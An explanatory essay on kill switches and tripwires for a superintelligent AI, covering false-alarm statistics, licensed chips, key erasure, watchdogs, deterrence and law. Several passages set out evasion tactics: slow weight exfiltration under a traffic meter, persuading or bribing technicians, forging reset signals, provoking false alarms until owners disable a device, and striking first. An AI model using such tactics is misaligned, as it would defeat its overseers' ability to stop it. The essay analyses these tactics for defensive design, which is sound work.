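A device that acts by default also causes false alarms. If the engineer forgets one winding in a thousand, the cluster has a 5% chance each year of losing power needlessly.

Makers can combine the two approaches, for example by having the meter on the data cable supply the steady current that holds the power contact closed. If someone cuts the meter's wires, the current stops and the contact opens, so damage to the meter causes a false alarm instead of a missed alarm.

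The Soviet Union designed a much larger system that combined several kinds of sensors with a dead man's switch. Called Perimeter, or the "dead hand", it was meant to retaliate if a surprise nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that accounts of it differ, and that some former officials deny it ever entered service. In the usual version, once someone had activated the system, sensors measured light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked for communications to the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, it passed the authority to launch to duty officers in a bunker, who made the final decision.

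### Why no program can screen every program for harm

An ideal trigger would predict whether the machine was going to harm anyone. The 2021 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al.) proves that no trigger can do this for every program.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted.

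Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose someone has written a checker that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
3. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world so that *T* can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
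4. The new program reaches its harmful part only if *T* stops, so it harms people exactly when *T* stops.
5. Give the new program to the checker. The answer reveals whether *T* stops.

Nothing can solve the halting problem for every program, so the checker cannot exist, and even a superintelligence couldn't write it.

The proof so far is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. They conclude that no algorithm can decide in every case whether to let the machine act.

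In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected to how people were reading this result. The proof rules out a method that works for all programs, but people usually want to know about one particular program. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can settle every mathematical statement. Developers could also design an AI that never runs arbitrary programs. The objection is correct but only partly reassuring, because, as CSER accepts, a particular program can still be too complicated for anyone to predict.

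Matthew Fox, a physicist, makes a narrower objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that generalises the halting problem, covers only questions about what a program outputs, but Fox argues that whether a machine is contained also depends on how it computes. A machine might write a secret in its memory and erase it before giving a harmless answer, and anyone watching the memory would have learned the secret. On this wider definition, Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a general test for containment exists, though Fox suspects that none does.

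#### Machines that always stop

A more practical answer is to build machines that are certain to stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) that developers should design this guarantee into AI systems. If a system always stops and its inputs have a fixed length, a checker could in principle try every input and examine every output. But there are far too many inputs to do this in practice. A 300-bit input, enough for about 37 letters, has roughly 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

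Melo and colleagues' methods for making a system stop include a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. Such a counter can be a simple device, though one inside the machine's own software would be easy to tamper with. The spring-driven timer in the basement does the same job. It stops the machine when the time runs out, so it doesn't have to predict whether the machine would ever stop by itself.

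Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that checking such a machine covers only one fixed system. A machine that rewrites its own code becomes a new system, and no general method can predict whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. People could check it again after every change, but the machine would have to wait for the result or run unchecked in the meantime.

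None of this rules out a device that works almost every time, and the reliability claim doesn't require perfection. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate checker might have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. But the theorem doesn't establish how large that rate would be against a machine that was trying to cause errors.

### Acting on a fact instead of a forecast

A fuse melts when the current passes a certain level, without predicting whether the current will become dangerous. A traffic meter can likewise check whether more than a certain amount of data left the building today. The halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from building either device, because a device can always determine whether a quantity has passed a set level.

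No general method can predict whether a program will halt, but a person can see when it has. Similarly, a trigger could respond to harm after it happened, but that would be too late to prevent it. The makers therefore need an earlier sign of danger, and earlier signs tend to be less reliable.

Suppose the cluster's daily outgoing traffic follows a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 gigabytes and a standard deviation of 100 gigabytes. The makers set the meter to cut the power at 1,372 gigabytes, which ordinary traffic will exceed about once in 10,000 days. If the machine tries to send out an extra 540 gigabytes of weights in one day, the meter will cut the power about 95% of the time.

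The meter is less reliable than those figures suggest if the machine learns how it works. If the machine sends 54 gigabytes a day for ten days, the chance that the meter trips on any of those days is about 0.7%. If the machine instead persuades a technician to carry the weights out on a portable drive, the meter won't detect the transfer.

Gumbau Mezquita proves a general version of this problem. For any checker that examines a limited set of a system's behaviours and approves the system if they all look right, there is some system that passes every check while breaking the rules outside that set. It can keep doing so however often it changes. The theorem shows only that such a system exists, and he says he is not claiming that one would arise by accident. But a superintelligence that knew what the checker examined could behave this way on purpose.

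Makers can do better by measuring something the machine can't avoid. To leave over the cable, the machine has to send its weights. A meter that added up all the traffic since installation and cut the power at 100 gigabytes would stop a 540-gigabyte copy from getting out, even if the machine spread it over ten years. But it would also shut down the cluster in the example after less than two and a half hours of ordinary work. The meter would suit a machine that only answered a few researchers in text. At 370 tokens a second and about five bytes per token, such a machine could write continuously for about 20 months before reaching the limit. The machine might still send out a much smaller version of itself, or do harm through the text.

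### How often an alarm would be real

Suppose a device has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per day and catches a dangerous machine 95% of the time. Suppose also that the machine has a 1% chance of becoming dangerous in any given year. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵ ≈ 3.6%.

The chance of a genuine alarm is 1% × 95%, or 0.95%. When the device fires, the probability that the danger is real is therefore about

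0.95 / (0.95 + 3.6) ≈ 21%,

or roughly one time in five. A device that is right on 9,999 ordinary days out of 10,000 would still usually be wrong when it fired, because ordinary days are so much more common than dangerous ones.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how likely the danger is. If the yearly chance were 10%, about 73% of alarms would be real, but fewer than 3% would be if it were 0.1%. People who disagree about how dangerous the machine is will therefore disagree about whether to believe the alarm.

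An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. If an alarm means there is a 21% chance that the machine is dangerous, destroying it is worthwhile whenever losing it would do less than about a fifth of the harm that a dangerous machine would do.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite system falsely signaled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real American attack would hardly have started with only five missiles. A simple device can't consider what an opponent would do, so one set to respond to the satellite signal would have acted on the false alarm.

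#### Where the numbers would come from

The figures in this example are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. To be 95% confident that a device's false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 10,000 per day, engineers would need about 30,000 days without a false alarm. That would take 82 years with one device, or one year with 82 identical devices on similar machines.

Detection is harder to measure. To be 95% confident that a device catches at least 95% of dangerous machines, engineers would need it to catch 59 in a row. Nobody has 59 dangerous superintelligences to test it on, and building them would be unsafe. Engineers could run drills in which a person or a weaker AI plays the machine, but a device that caught all of those might still miss a more capable opponent.

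### Requiring devices to agree

One way to reduce false alarms is to install three devices and cut the power only if at least two of them fire on the same day. If each device has a chance *p* of firing, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fire is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

With *p* = 1/10,000, this is about 3 in 100 million per day, or 1 in 91,000 per year. The same formula gives the chance of catching a real danger, which is 99.3% with *p* = 95%, so the chance of missing one falls from 5% to 0.7%.

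| Rule for acting | False alarm in a year | Missed alarm when the danger is real | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One device alone | 3.6% | 5% | 21% |
| Any one of three devices | 10.4% | 1 in 8,000 | 9% |
| At least two of three | 1 in 91,000 | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| All three | 1 in 2.7 billion | 14% | Almost 100% |

A system that acts only when at least two of three devices agree is less likely than a single device to act when it shouldn't or fail to act when it should. Each device is right much more often than it is wrong, so two of them rarely make the same mistake at once.

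This depends on the devices failing independently, and shared causes of failure would remove much of the gain. If power surges that set off all three devices caused a tenth of each one's false alarms, the yearly chance of a false alarm would be about 1 in 270 instead of 1 in 91,000.

Missed alarms are a greater worry than false alarms because the machine can cause them on purpose. Three meters on the same cable would all miss a machine that sent its weights out slowly. A better set would be one meter on the cable, another on the power supply and a detector for people carrying drives out of the building. But each of these detects only some kinds of danger. If someone carried the machine's weights out on a drive, probably only the detector would go off, and the two-of-three rule requires two devices. Allowing any one device to act alone would catch this case but cause many more false alarms.

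### The always-or-never rule

Designers of nuclear weapons have worked on this conflict for decades. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Nuclear Weapons Mission* (2011), the American government requires that its weapons always work when someone with authority orders their use and never detonate otherwise. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) calls this the always/never dilemma, following the political scientist Peter Feaver. Letting junior commanders fire allows a faster response but raises the risk that someone fires without orders. Requiring several layers of approval reduces that risk, but an enemy may destroy the government's weapons or kill its leaders before the approval arrives.

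The same conflict occurs inside the weapon. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that any part added to prevent an accidental explosion can also fail and turn the weapon into a dud. When Sandia engineers wanted to add sensors to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the US Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. The "all three" row of the table shows that adding devices that must all agree almost eliminates false alarms but nearly triples missed alarms.

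Changing the threshold of a single device also reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If the makers lower the traffic meter's limit from 1,372 gigabytes to 1,300, it misses fewer than 1% of one-day copying attempts, but the chance of a false alarm in a year rises to 39%. If they raise the limit to 1,450, the yearly chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.1%, but the meter misses 18% of attempts. The two-of-three rule reduces both errors because it uses more evidence.

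#### When an accident looks like an order

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One had four safety mechanisms. According to Weaver, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of them, and only one low-voltage switch kept the firing signal from the explosives. Some of the mechanisms on bombs of that period measured acceleration or air pressure to check that the bomb was falling from an aircraft. But a bomb falls in much the same way whether the crew drops it or the aircraft comes apart, so these sensors could correctly detect a fall but not whether anyone intended it.

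The engineers' solution was a unique signal, which *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes as an unambiguous sign of human intent that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate. Switches keep electrical energy away from the explosives until the signal arrives.

A unique signal would help with a bomb that people set off by hand, because lightning or a short circuit would be very unlikely to produce it. It doesn't help a tripwire, since nobody is there to send the signal. For a dead man's switch, the engineer would send the signal to keep the machine running, so a superintelligent machine, unlike lightning or a short circuit, would have a reason to forge it and might try to do so.

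Nuclear weapons are also poorly suited to this purpose because they are designed to stop working in an accident. Their designers include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs and that reliably breaks in a fire or a crash before the protective switches give way. If such a bomb were under the data center, a machine that could start a fire in the basement might disable the bomb. The designers could leave out the weak link, but then an ordinary fire might set the bomb off.

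American designers must keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in normal conditions below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, and Sandia National Laboratories expects weapons to lie dormant for up to 30 years. Over 30 years, the two-of-three rule in the table would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing a false alarm, more than 300,000 times the limit. The rule could still be good enough to trigger a power switch, because people can turn the power back on after a false alarm.

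### What operators do after a false alarm

False alarms also cause missed dangers, because people stop trusting the device. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to give false positives. The single device in the example has a 52% chance of at least one false alarm in twenty years. If its owners disconnect it after the first one, it has a 48% chance of still being connected at the end of that period, which reduces its chance of catching a danger that arises then from 95% to about 46%.

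The crew of the Deepwater Horizon kept the rig's general alarm from sounding automatically. PBS reported that Mike Williams, the technician who testified about it, said the system had been in that state for a year. Transocean, which owned the rig, denied that this was an oversight or a matter of convenience. In a statement that Fox News quoted, it said that the rig's hundreds of individual alarms were working, that a person on the bridge controlled the general alarm, and that too many false alarms could be a safety risk.

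Transocean's concern about false alarms was reasonable, since people who hear many of them may be slow to respond to a real one. But on either account, someone on the bridge had to decide to sound the general alarm during an emergency. The owners of a superintelligent machine could also choose to have a person trigger the device, for equally sensible reasons. They would then lose the main advantage of a simple device, which is that the machine can't talk it out of acting.

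Owners can weaken a device without disconnecting it. After a costly shutdown, they might raise the traffic meter's limit from 1,372 gigabytes to 1,450 and consider the change small, but the meter would then miss more than three times as many copying attempts.

A superintelligence could cause false alarms deliberately. By sending bursts of harmless data, it could trip the meter several times in a month, each time with an innocent explanation. Each shutdown might stop it for only a few hours, and the owners would lose patience sooner. This trick doesn't work against a bomb, because the first false alarm would destroy the machine. However, that loss would be so expensive that the owners would probably choose a less sensitive trigger from the start.

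Makers could install two triggers, a sensitive one that cuts the power and a stricter one that sets off a bomb. A false alarm would then usually shut the machine down for a few hours, and people could inspect it before turning it back on. But if only one alarm in five is real, the inspectors will find nothing wrong most of the time, and they may be in the habit of restarting the machine by the time a real alarm comes.

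## Destroying a machine in one place

A superintelligent machine is easiest to destroy when its makers know where every copy is. Suppose they have trained it in one building, keep all the backups there, and have not connected it to the internet. They can install any device they like before they switch the machine on, and four kinds are available.

| Device | What keeps it from acting | What sets it off | What it destroys | What survives |
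| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timed power switch | Someone rewinds it | Nobody rewinds it in time | Unsaved work in the chips' working memory | The weights on disk |
| Chips that need permission | Signed permissions from outside | The last permission runs out | Nothing permanently | The weights and the chips |
| Hardware that erases its keys | An intact case, or a regular signal | Tampering, or a missed signal | The keys that decrypt the weights | Unreadable data, and any spare key |
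| Explosives, fire or shredding | A safety catch | A person, a timer or a tripwire | Computers and disks within reach | Anything elsewhere, and perhaps some disks |

### Cutting the power

The contact in a spring timer is far too small to carry a data center's current. A site as large as New Carlisle draws about 17,000 amperes at 34,500 volts, and engineers would divide that current among several large circuit breakers. The timer could control each breaker through a holding coil, an electromagnet that keeps the breaker closed only while a small current flows through it. When the spring runs down, the timer cuts the current to the coils and the breakers open. The breakers must sit between the computers and every source of power, including the batteries and diesel generators, or the machine will keep running on backup power.

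Nuclear engineers use a similar arrangement. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. Cutting the current releases the rods, and gravity pulls them into the core, where they stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. A power failure also shuts the reactor down this way. The emergency stop button on a factory machine is simple too. Pressing it forces the electrical contacts apart, even if heat has lightly welded them together, and the button stays down until someone resets it.

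These devices work very well but sometimes fail. On 25 February 1983, the protection system at the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey signalled a shutdown, but the two breakers, either of which could have cut the current to the rods, both stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators blamed poor maintenance of the part that opens a breaker when its holding current stops. They also found that the breakers had failed the same way three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had happened to shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

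Nothing at Salem was trying to keep the breakers closed, so the record of emergency stops shows only how reliable a timer would be against a machine that didn't resist.

An emergency stop may also leave part of the danger in place. At Fukushima in 2011, control rods stopped the chain reaction when the earthquake struck, but radioactive decay kept heating the fuel, and three cores melted after the tsunami disabled the cooling. When a timer cuts the power to an AI, the weights remain on disk, and anyone who restores the power can run them again.

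### Chips that need permission

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed hardware that would run a program only with a proof that the program met certain conditions. One possible condition is that an AI must stop when it no longer has valid permission. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a small, simple checker could verify proofs written by a superintelligence. But a proof gives no protection if the conditions leave something out or the physical chip doesn't match its design.

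Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a more specific design. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some operation that the chip can't do without. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, and the block stops its part of the chip from working.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever grants permission.
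3. That person or organisation signs the number with a secret key and returns the result, called a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip again.

An old licence can't be reused because the block picks a new random number each time. The chip stores only a public key, which can check signatures but can't create them, so taking the chip apart wouldn't help anyone forge a licence.

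This is a dead man's switch, and Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar system, in which chips stop or slow down severely once they have done their licensed amount of computing, even without a network connection.

Using thousands of blocks makes physical tampering much harder. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100 chip. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks, the attacker has to disable 500, and each attempt has an independent 99% chance of doing no damage. The chance of unlocking the chip is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. To get eight working chips, enough to run some large models,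 the attacker would have to try about 1,200.

That calculation doesn't apply to a flaw that all the blocks share. A mistake in the common design, or a stolen signing key, could defeat every block at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography. He also designed mainly against a weaker opponent than a superintelligence: a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The design doesn't aim to prevent unlocking on a much smaller scale, so a machine that needs only eight chips could succeed.

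In a single building, though, the machine would need robots or human help to tamper with a chip. It would probably find it easier to persuade someone to keep signing licences. Petrie suggests making licences last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work, but this might also give the machine enough time before the last licence ran out.

### Erasing the keys

If the disks hold the weights only in encrypted form, erasing the key makes them unreadable, which can be much quicker than overwriting them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 1.56 terabytes, which would take 13 minutes to overwrite at two gigabytes per second. The key could be 32 bytes long, and a circuit can erase that in a fraction of a second. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys of this length, so a computer that tried a billion billion every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one. A superintelligence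 could do better only if the cipher had a weakness or someone had kept a copy of the key.

Banks already store encryption keys in hardware security modules, which are sealed boxes that can erase the keys. In the most secure models, a mesh of fine wires surrounds the electronics, and the module wipes its keys if someone drills through the mesh or makes the box unusually cold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules about their use. One rule could require the chips to encrypt model weights before sending them out of the enclosure, possibly so that only certain other devices can decrypt them. A backup in another city would then become useless as soon as those devices lost their keys, whereas a bomb at one site would leave the backup intact.

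Tamper protection has a mixed record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a hardware expert who said that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they had got hold of. Academics also said that hardware companies rarely ask leading research groups to test their products. These are the opinions of a few people, and a researcher who can physically handle a module has tools that an AI without a body lacks. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also says that early versions of its own design may have to compromise on security.

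Tamper sensors guard mainly against people who open the box, and the machine may not need to open it. While the machine runs, its chips work with decrypted weights, so a software flaw could let it copy the weights without triggering the sensors.

To make the box destroy the machine, its makers would have to connect the erasing circuit to a timer or a tripwire. For example, the box could erase the key if no engineer had sent a signal for a week. Of the devices discussed here, this one seems the most promising for a machine in one place. It is small and fast, engineers can test it repeatedly with a dummy key, and it injures nobody. But a single forgotten signal would destroy a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The owners would be strongly tempted to keep a spare key in a safe, in which case the device would only pause the machine until someone retrieved the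 spare.

### Destroying the hardware

A bomb or a fire can destroy unencrypted weights, but it has to reach every disk that holds a copy. Each server that runs a model may have its own copy, so a site the size of New Carlisle could contain about 70,000. At one minute per server, a single shredder would need about seven weeks to destroy the disks.

Explosions are faster, but the data on a disk can survive severe damage. In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up about 60 km above Texas. Searchers later found a hard drive from one of its experiments in a dry lake bed, and specialists recovered about 99% of the data. The US National Security Agency requires its contractors to grind solid-state drives into pieces no more than two millimetres across, because an intact memory chip may still be readable. An electromagnetic pulse could ruin a server's electronics without reliably erasing its data.

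Explosives also put the staff in danger. Evacuating them first requires an alarm, which the machine may notice. The technicians who maintain a bomb have a reason to want it disconnected. If the makers encrypt all the weights, they can use a much smaller charge, because it only has to destroy the module that holds the key.

### Watchdog hardware

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want a way to eradicate a superintelligence from every computer in the world. They argue that it needs power, a processor and a network to act, but that only its memory defines it, so they would delete its code and data instead of just cutting the power.

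The proposed watchdogs are small, separate processors that sit on the connection between a computer's main processor and its disk or network. Data has to pass through them, so software on the main processor can't go around them. A watchdog also keeps its instructions physically separate from the data it receives, so it can't run data from the machine as a command. One watchdog calculates a fingerprint for each program, a short code based on the program's contents, and blocks any program whose fingerprint isn't on a trusted list. Another looks for suspicious network traffic. A third freezes the main processor for a millisecond and inspects its memory.

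The kill switch could be part of these watchdogs. It would be triggered by a radio broadcast or an internet message, or when a local dead man's switch stopped receiving a regular "All-OK" signal. The computer would then enter a safe mode, remove the AI and block it from returning. People would have to destroy or refit any old equipment that lacked the hardware. That would be a huge job worldwide but manageable in a single building, where the makers could install the hardware in every computer in advance.

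Separating the safety hardware from the main processor is a good idea, since it removes the easiest way to tamper with a safety program. But the proposal has no test results, and a fingerprint check on programs would miss a present-day AI's weights, which approved software loads as data. A trusted program could therefore run a dangerous model, so the makers would need a list of approved weights too.

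Watchdogs are also much more complicated than a timer. They need updated lists from trusted servers, so their reliability depends on those servers and the people who run them. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy try to protect the watchdogs' connection to the servers with special hardware that never reveals its encryption keys. They acknowledge that an AI that helped design the processors could leave hidden weaknesses in the watchdogs, and suggest publishing the designs for many experts to check.

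### Threatening the machine

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy hope people would rarely have to use the switch. If the machine knew that people could destroy it and that it would not outlive humanity, it might obey the law to protect itself.

A simple model shows when this would work. Let *B* be the value to the machine of behaving well if nobody destroys it, and *A* the value of a successful attack. Let *q* be the chance that the device destroys the machine if it attacks, and *r* the chance that the device destroys it even though it behaves. The threat deters the machine when

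(1 − *q*)*A* < (1 − *r*)*B*.

Suppose a successful attack is worth ten times as much as good behaviour, so the machine would attack if there were no device. If *q* is 95%, attacking is worth 0.5*B*, and the threat works as long as *r* is below 50%.

The same model also supports the main objection, that a threat gives the machine a reason to strike first. Suppose *A* is only 0.8*B*, so the machine would rather cooperate if there were no device. Its makers then install a bomb that has a 52% chance of destroying a well-behaved machine by mistake within twenty years. If a surprise attack on the bomb would succeed 80% of the time, attacking is worth 0.64*B* and behaving well is worth only 0.48*B*, so the machine now does better by attacking.

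In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described a similar danger between nuclear powers. Two countries that would both prefer peace may still go to war if each fears that the other is about to attack. The machine could attack much more quietly, for example by bribing the technician who looks after the bomb.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy expect the machine to do everything it can to disable the switch, build its own means of destroying humanity, or move somewhere people can't reach. They think its easiest option would be to influence politics until people gave up the switch voluntarily. Part of their answer is to let cooperative machines keep backups, so that a machine that behaved well would lose less if people used the switch. In the model, this has a similar effect to lowering *r*. But people would then be deliberately keeping a copy of the machine, and they might be wrong about which machines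 were cooperative.

A threat also works only if the machine knows about it, which conflicts with keeping the device secret. The makers could reveal that the bomb exists but hide its location. A timer makes the threat more believable than a person would, because a person might lose their nerve. Even so, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy warn that a machine might not understand deterrence, in which case people would have to rely on the device to destroy it.

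### Copies the devices miss

A reader of *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* objected that a dead man's switch is useless if the machine can reach hardware without one. To prevent this, people would have to stop the machine from copying itself and from persuading anyone to copy it. The reader thought that anyone who could guarantee this had probably already solved the problem of giving machines safe goals. That seems too strong, because the makers can keep track of a set of files without knowing the machine's goals, though a guarantee would be hard to give.

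A backup that the company keeps somewhere else is much less of a problem if it is encrypted. A stolen, unencrypted copy is worse, because nothing the company does in its own building will affect it.

Chips that need continuing approval to run could help if the thief had no others, but the makers of a machine in one building control only the chips it runs on there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that smuggled chips would be useless without this approval, but also that such features take time to develop and that a thief could use older chips that lack them. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed chips with an "operating license." According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), CNAS thought that countries would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge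 AI chip had the mechanism.

### Who controls the switch

People could misuse a switch that works. If attackers stole Petrie's signing keys, they could license as many chips as they liked. If they destroyed every copy of the keys, all the chips would stop for good, so a blackmailer who controlled the keys could threaten every company that depended on the chips.

Another reader of *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* worried that the engineer who resets the switch could threaten to let the timer run down unless the machine did her a favour. If the machine wanted to survive, this would give one employee great power over it and give the machine a strong reason to get rid of her.

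Petrie's answer to theft is to require several independent parties to sign each licence. Suppose there are *n* keyholders and any *m* of them can renew a licence. A thief then needs *m* keys to keep the chips running, while a blackmailer who wants to stop them needs to control

*n* − *m* + 1

of the keyholders. Raising *m* by one makes the thief's job harder by one key and the blackmailer's easier by one.

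If all five keyholders must sign the machine's licence, one missing signature stops the machine. If each keyholder has an independent 2% chance each year of dying, disappearing or resorting to blackmail, the machine has about a 10% chance each year of losing its licence needlessly. If any three can sign, that chance falls to about 1 in 13,000. But requiring only three signatures also makes it easier for the machine to get a licence when all five keyholders want to stop it. If it has an independent 30% chance of persuading each of them to sign, its chance of getting a licence rises from about 0.25% to 16%.

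### What the law requires

Lawmakers who want shutdown features have mostly asked for ways to pause an AI. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it safely. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* expresses doubt about how well this would work in practice. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

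Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. It would also require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop their models and cut off users. An order could follow if, for example, a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights, which would help investigators find out what went wrong but would rule out destroying the machine at that point. According to Roll Call, a company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

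The bill would not cover the machine described at the start of this section. It applies to companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and a superintelligence that its makers were still studying in a sealed building would have no customers. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in that preceded the bill began during such a test and involved an unreleased model. In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee.

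Governments may already have some power to shut models down. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein thinks the order showed that the government has enormous power over leading AI models but no coherent legal standard for using it (summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026).

In Britain, *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems in them during an emergency. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports a similar proposal in the House of Lords. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government rejected the idea in September 2026 because blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere. This is a good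 objection for a widely available model, but it doesn't apply to one whose only copy is in a British building.

#### What the industry thinks

Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that the switches would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. An opinion piece in CyberScoop, a security news site, makes the same case against Lieu's bill, comparing it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read private messages. This concern is serious for any switch that works over a network, since someone else might learn to use it, but much weaker for a spring timer in a basement, which an attacker would have to visit.

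AI companies have been more willing to build shutdown procedures into their own operations. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitoring system raises an alarm, staff must pause the AI's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This resembles a dead man's switch because the default is to stop, but people must carry out the pause. OpenAI wants to automate shutdowns for severe problems.

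American lawmakers concerned with chips have concentrated on smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips, such as inspections or a signal from the chip. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access To AI Chips* (2026) reported in November that Congress might include three chip measures in its annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips. Location checks could help people find a machine's hardware, but they would still need another device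 to stop the machine.

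## Destroying a machine that has spread across the world

Once a superintelligent machine has copies in many countries, a timer or bomb in the building where it began can stop only the copies there. People would need a way to reach every computer the machine might be using, probably within days. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do by itself, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He is one of the two RAND researchers who think people can build reliable safeguards against a superintelligence.

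In his scenario, the machine has spread around the world or soon will, can keep running without people to maintain it, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He considers setting off nuclear weapons in space to produce an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to fight the machine. He thinks the last option is more likely to work than the others, but it is not an unintelligent mechanism. He leaves out cutting the power to individual data centers because it is too local, and missile strikes because they would be hard to extend to the whole world. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, he took up the subject partly because people who discuss these scenarios "throw out these wild options" as though they would work.

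### An electromagnetic pulse from space

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space gives off gamma rays, which hit the upper atmosphere and knock electrons off air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, and as they turn they send a burst of radio waves towards the ground. The burst peaks within a few billionths of a second. The explosion causes no blast on the ground, because there is almost no air around it to carry one.

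A slower pulse follows, lasting from seconds to minutes, and drives currents through long power lines. Vermeer concentrates on the fast pulse because it can damage electronics directly. Any wire or metal track in its path acts as an antenna. For a short one, the voltage is roughly

voltage ≈ field strength × length.

The standard estimate of the peak field is 50,000 volts per metre, so a conductor one centimetre long picks up about 500 volts. The processor in a server runs on about one volt. Some devices would only need restarting after such a spike, while others would never work again. Longer cables pick up more energy, so a computer plugged into a long cable is more likely to be damaged than a phone in someone's pocket.

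Using a bigger bomb hardly helps. Above a certain size, the electric field stays at around 50,000 volts per metre because the freed electrons make the air conductive, which short-circuits the field.

Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field tenfold, which would leave 50 volts in the one-centimetre conductor. Brick and concrete give less protection, but still help. Surge protectors and the parts that protect many modern devices from static electricity also reduce the damage, which depends too on which way the wires run and whether the device is switched on. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the overall effect without setting off a real pulse, and that large computing sites may be among the better-shielded targets.

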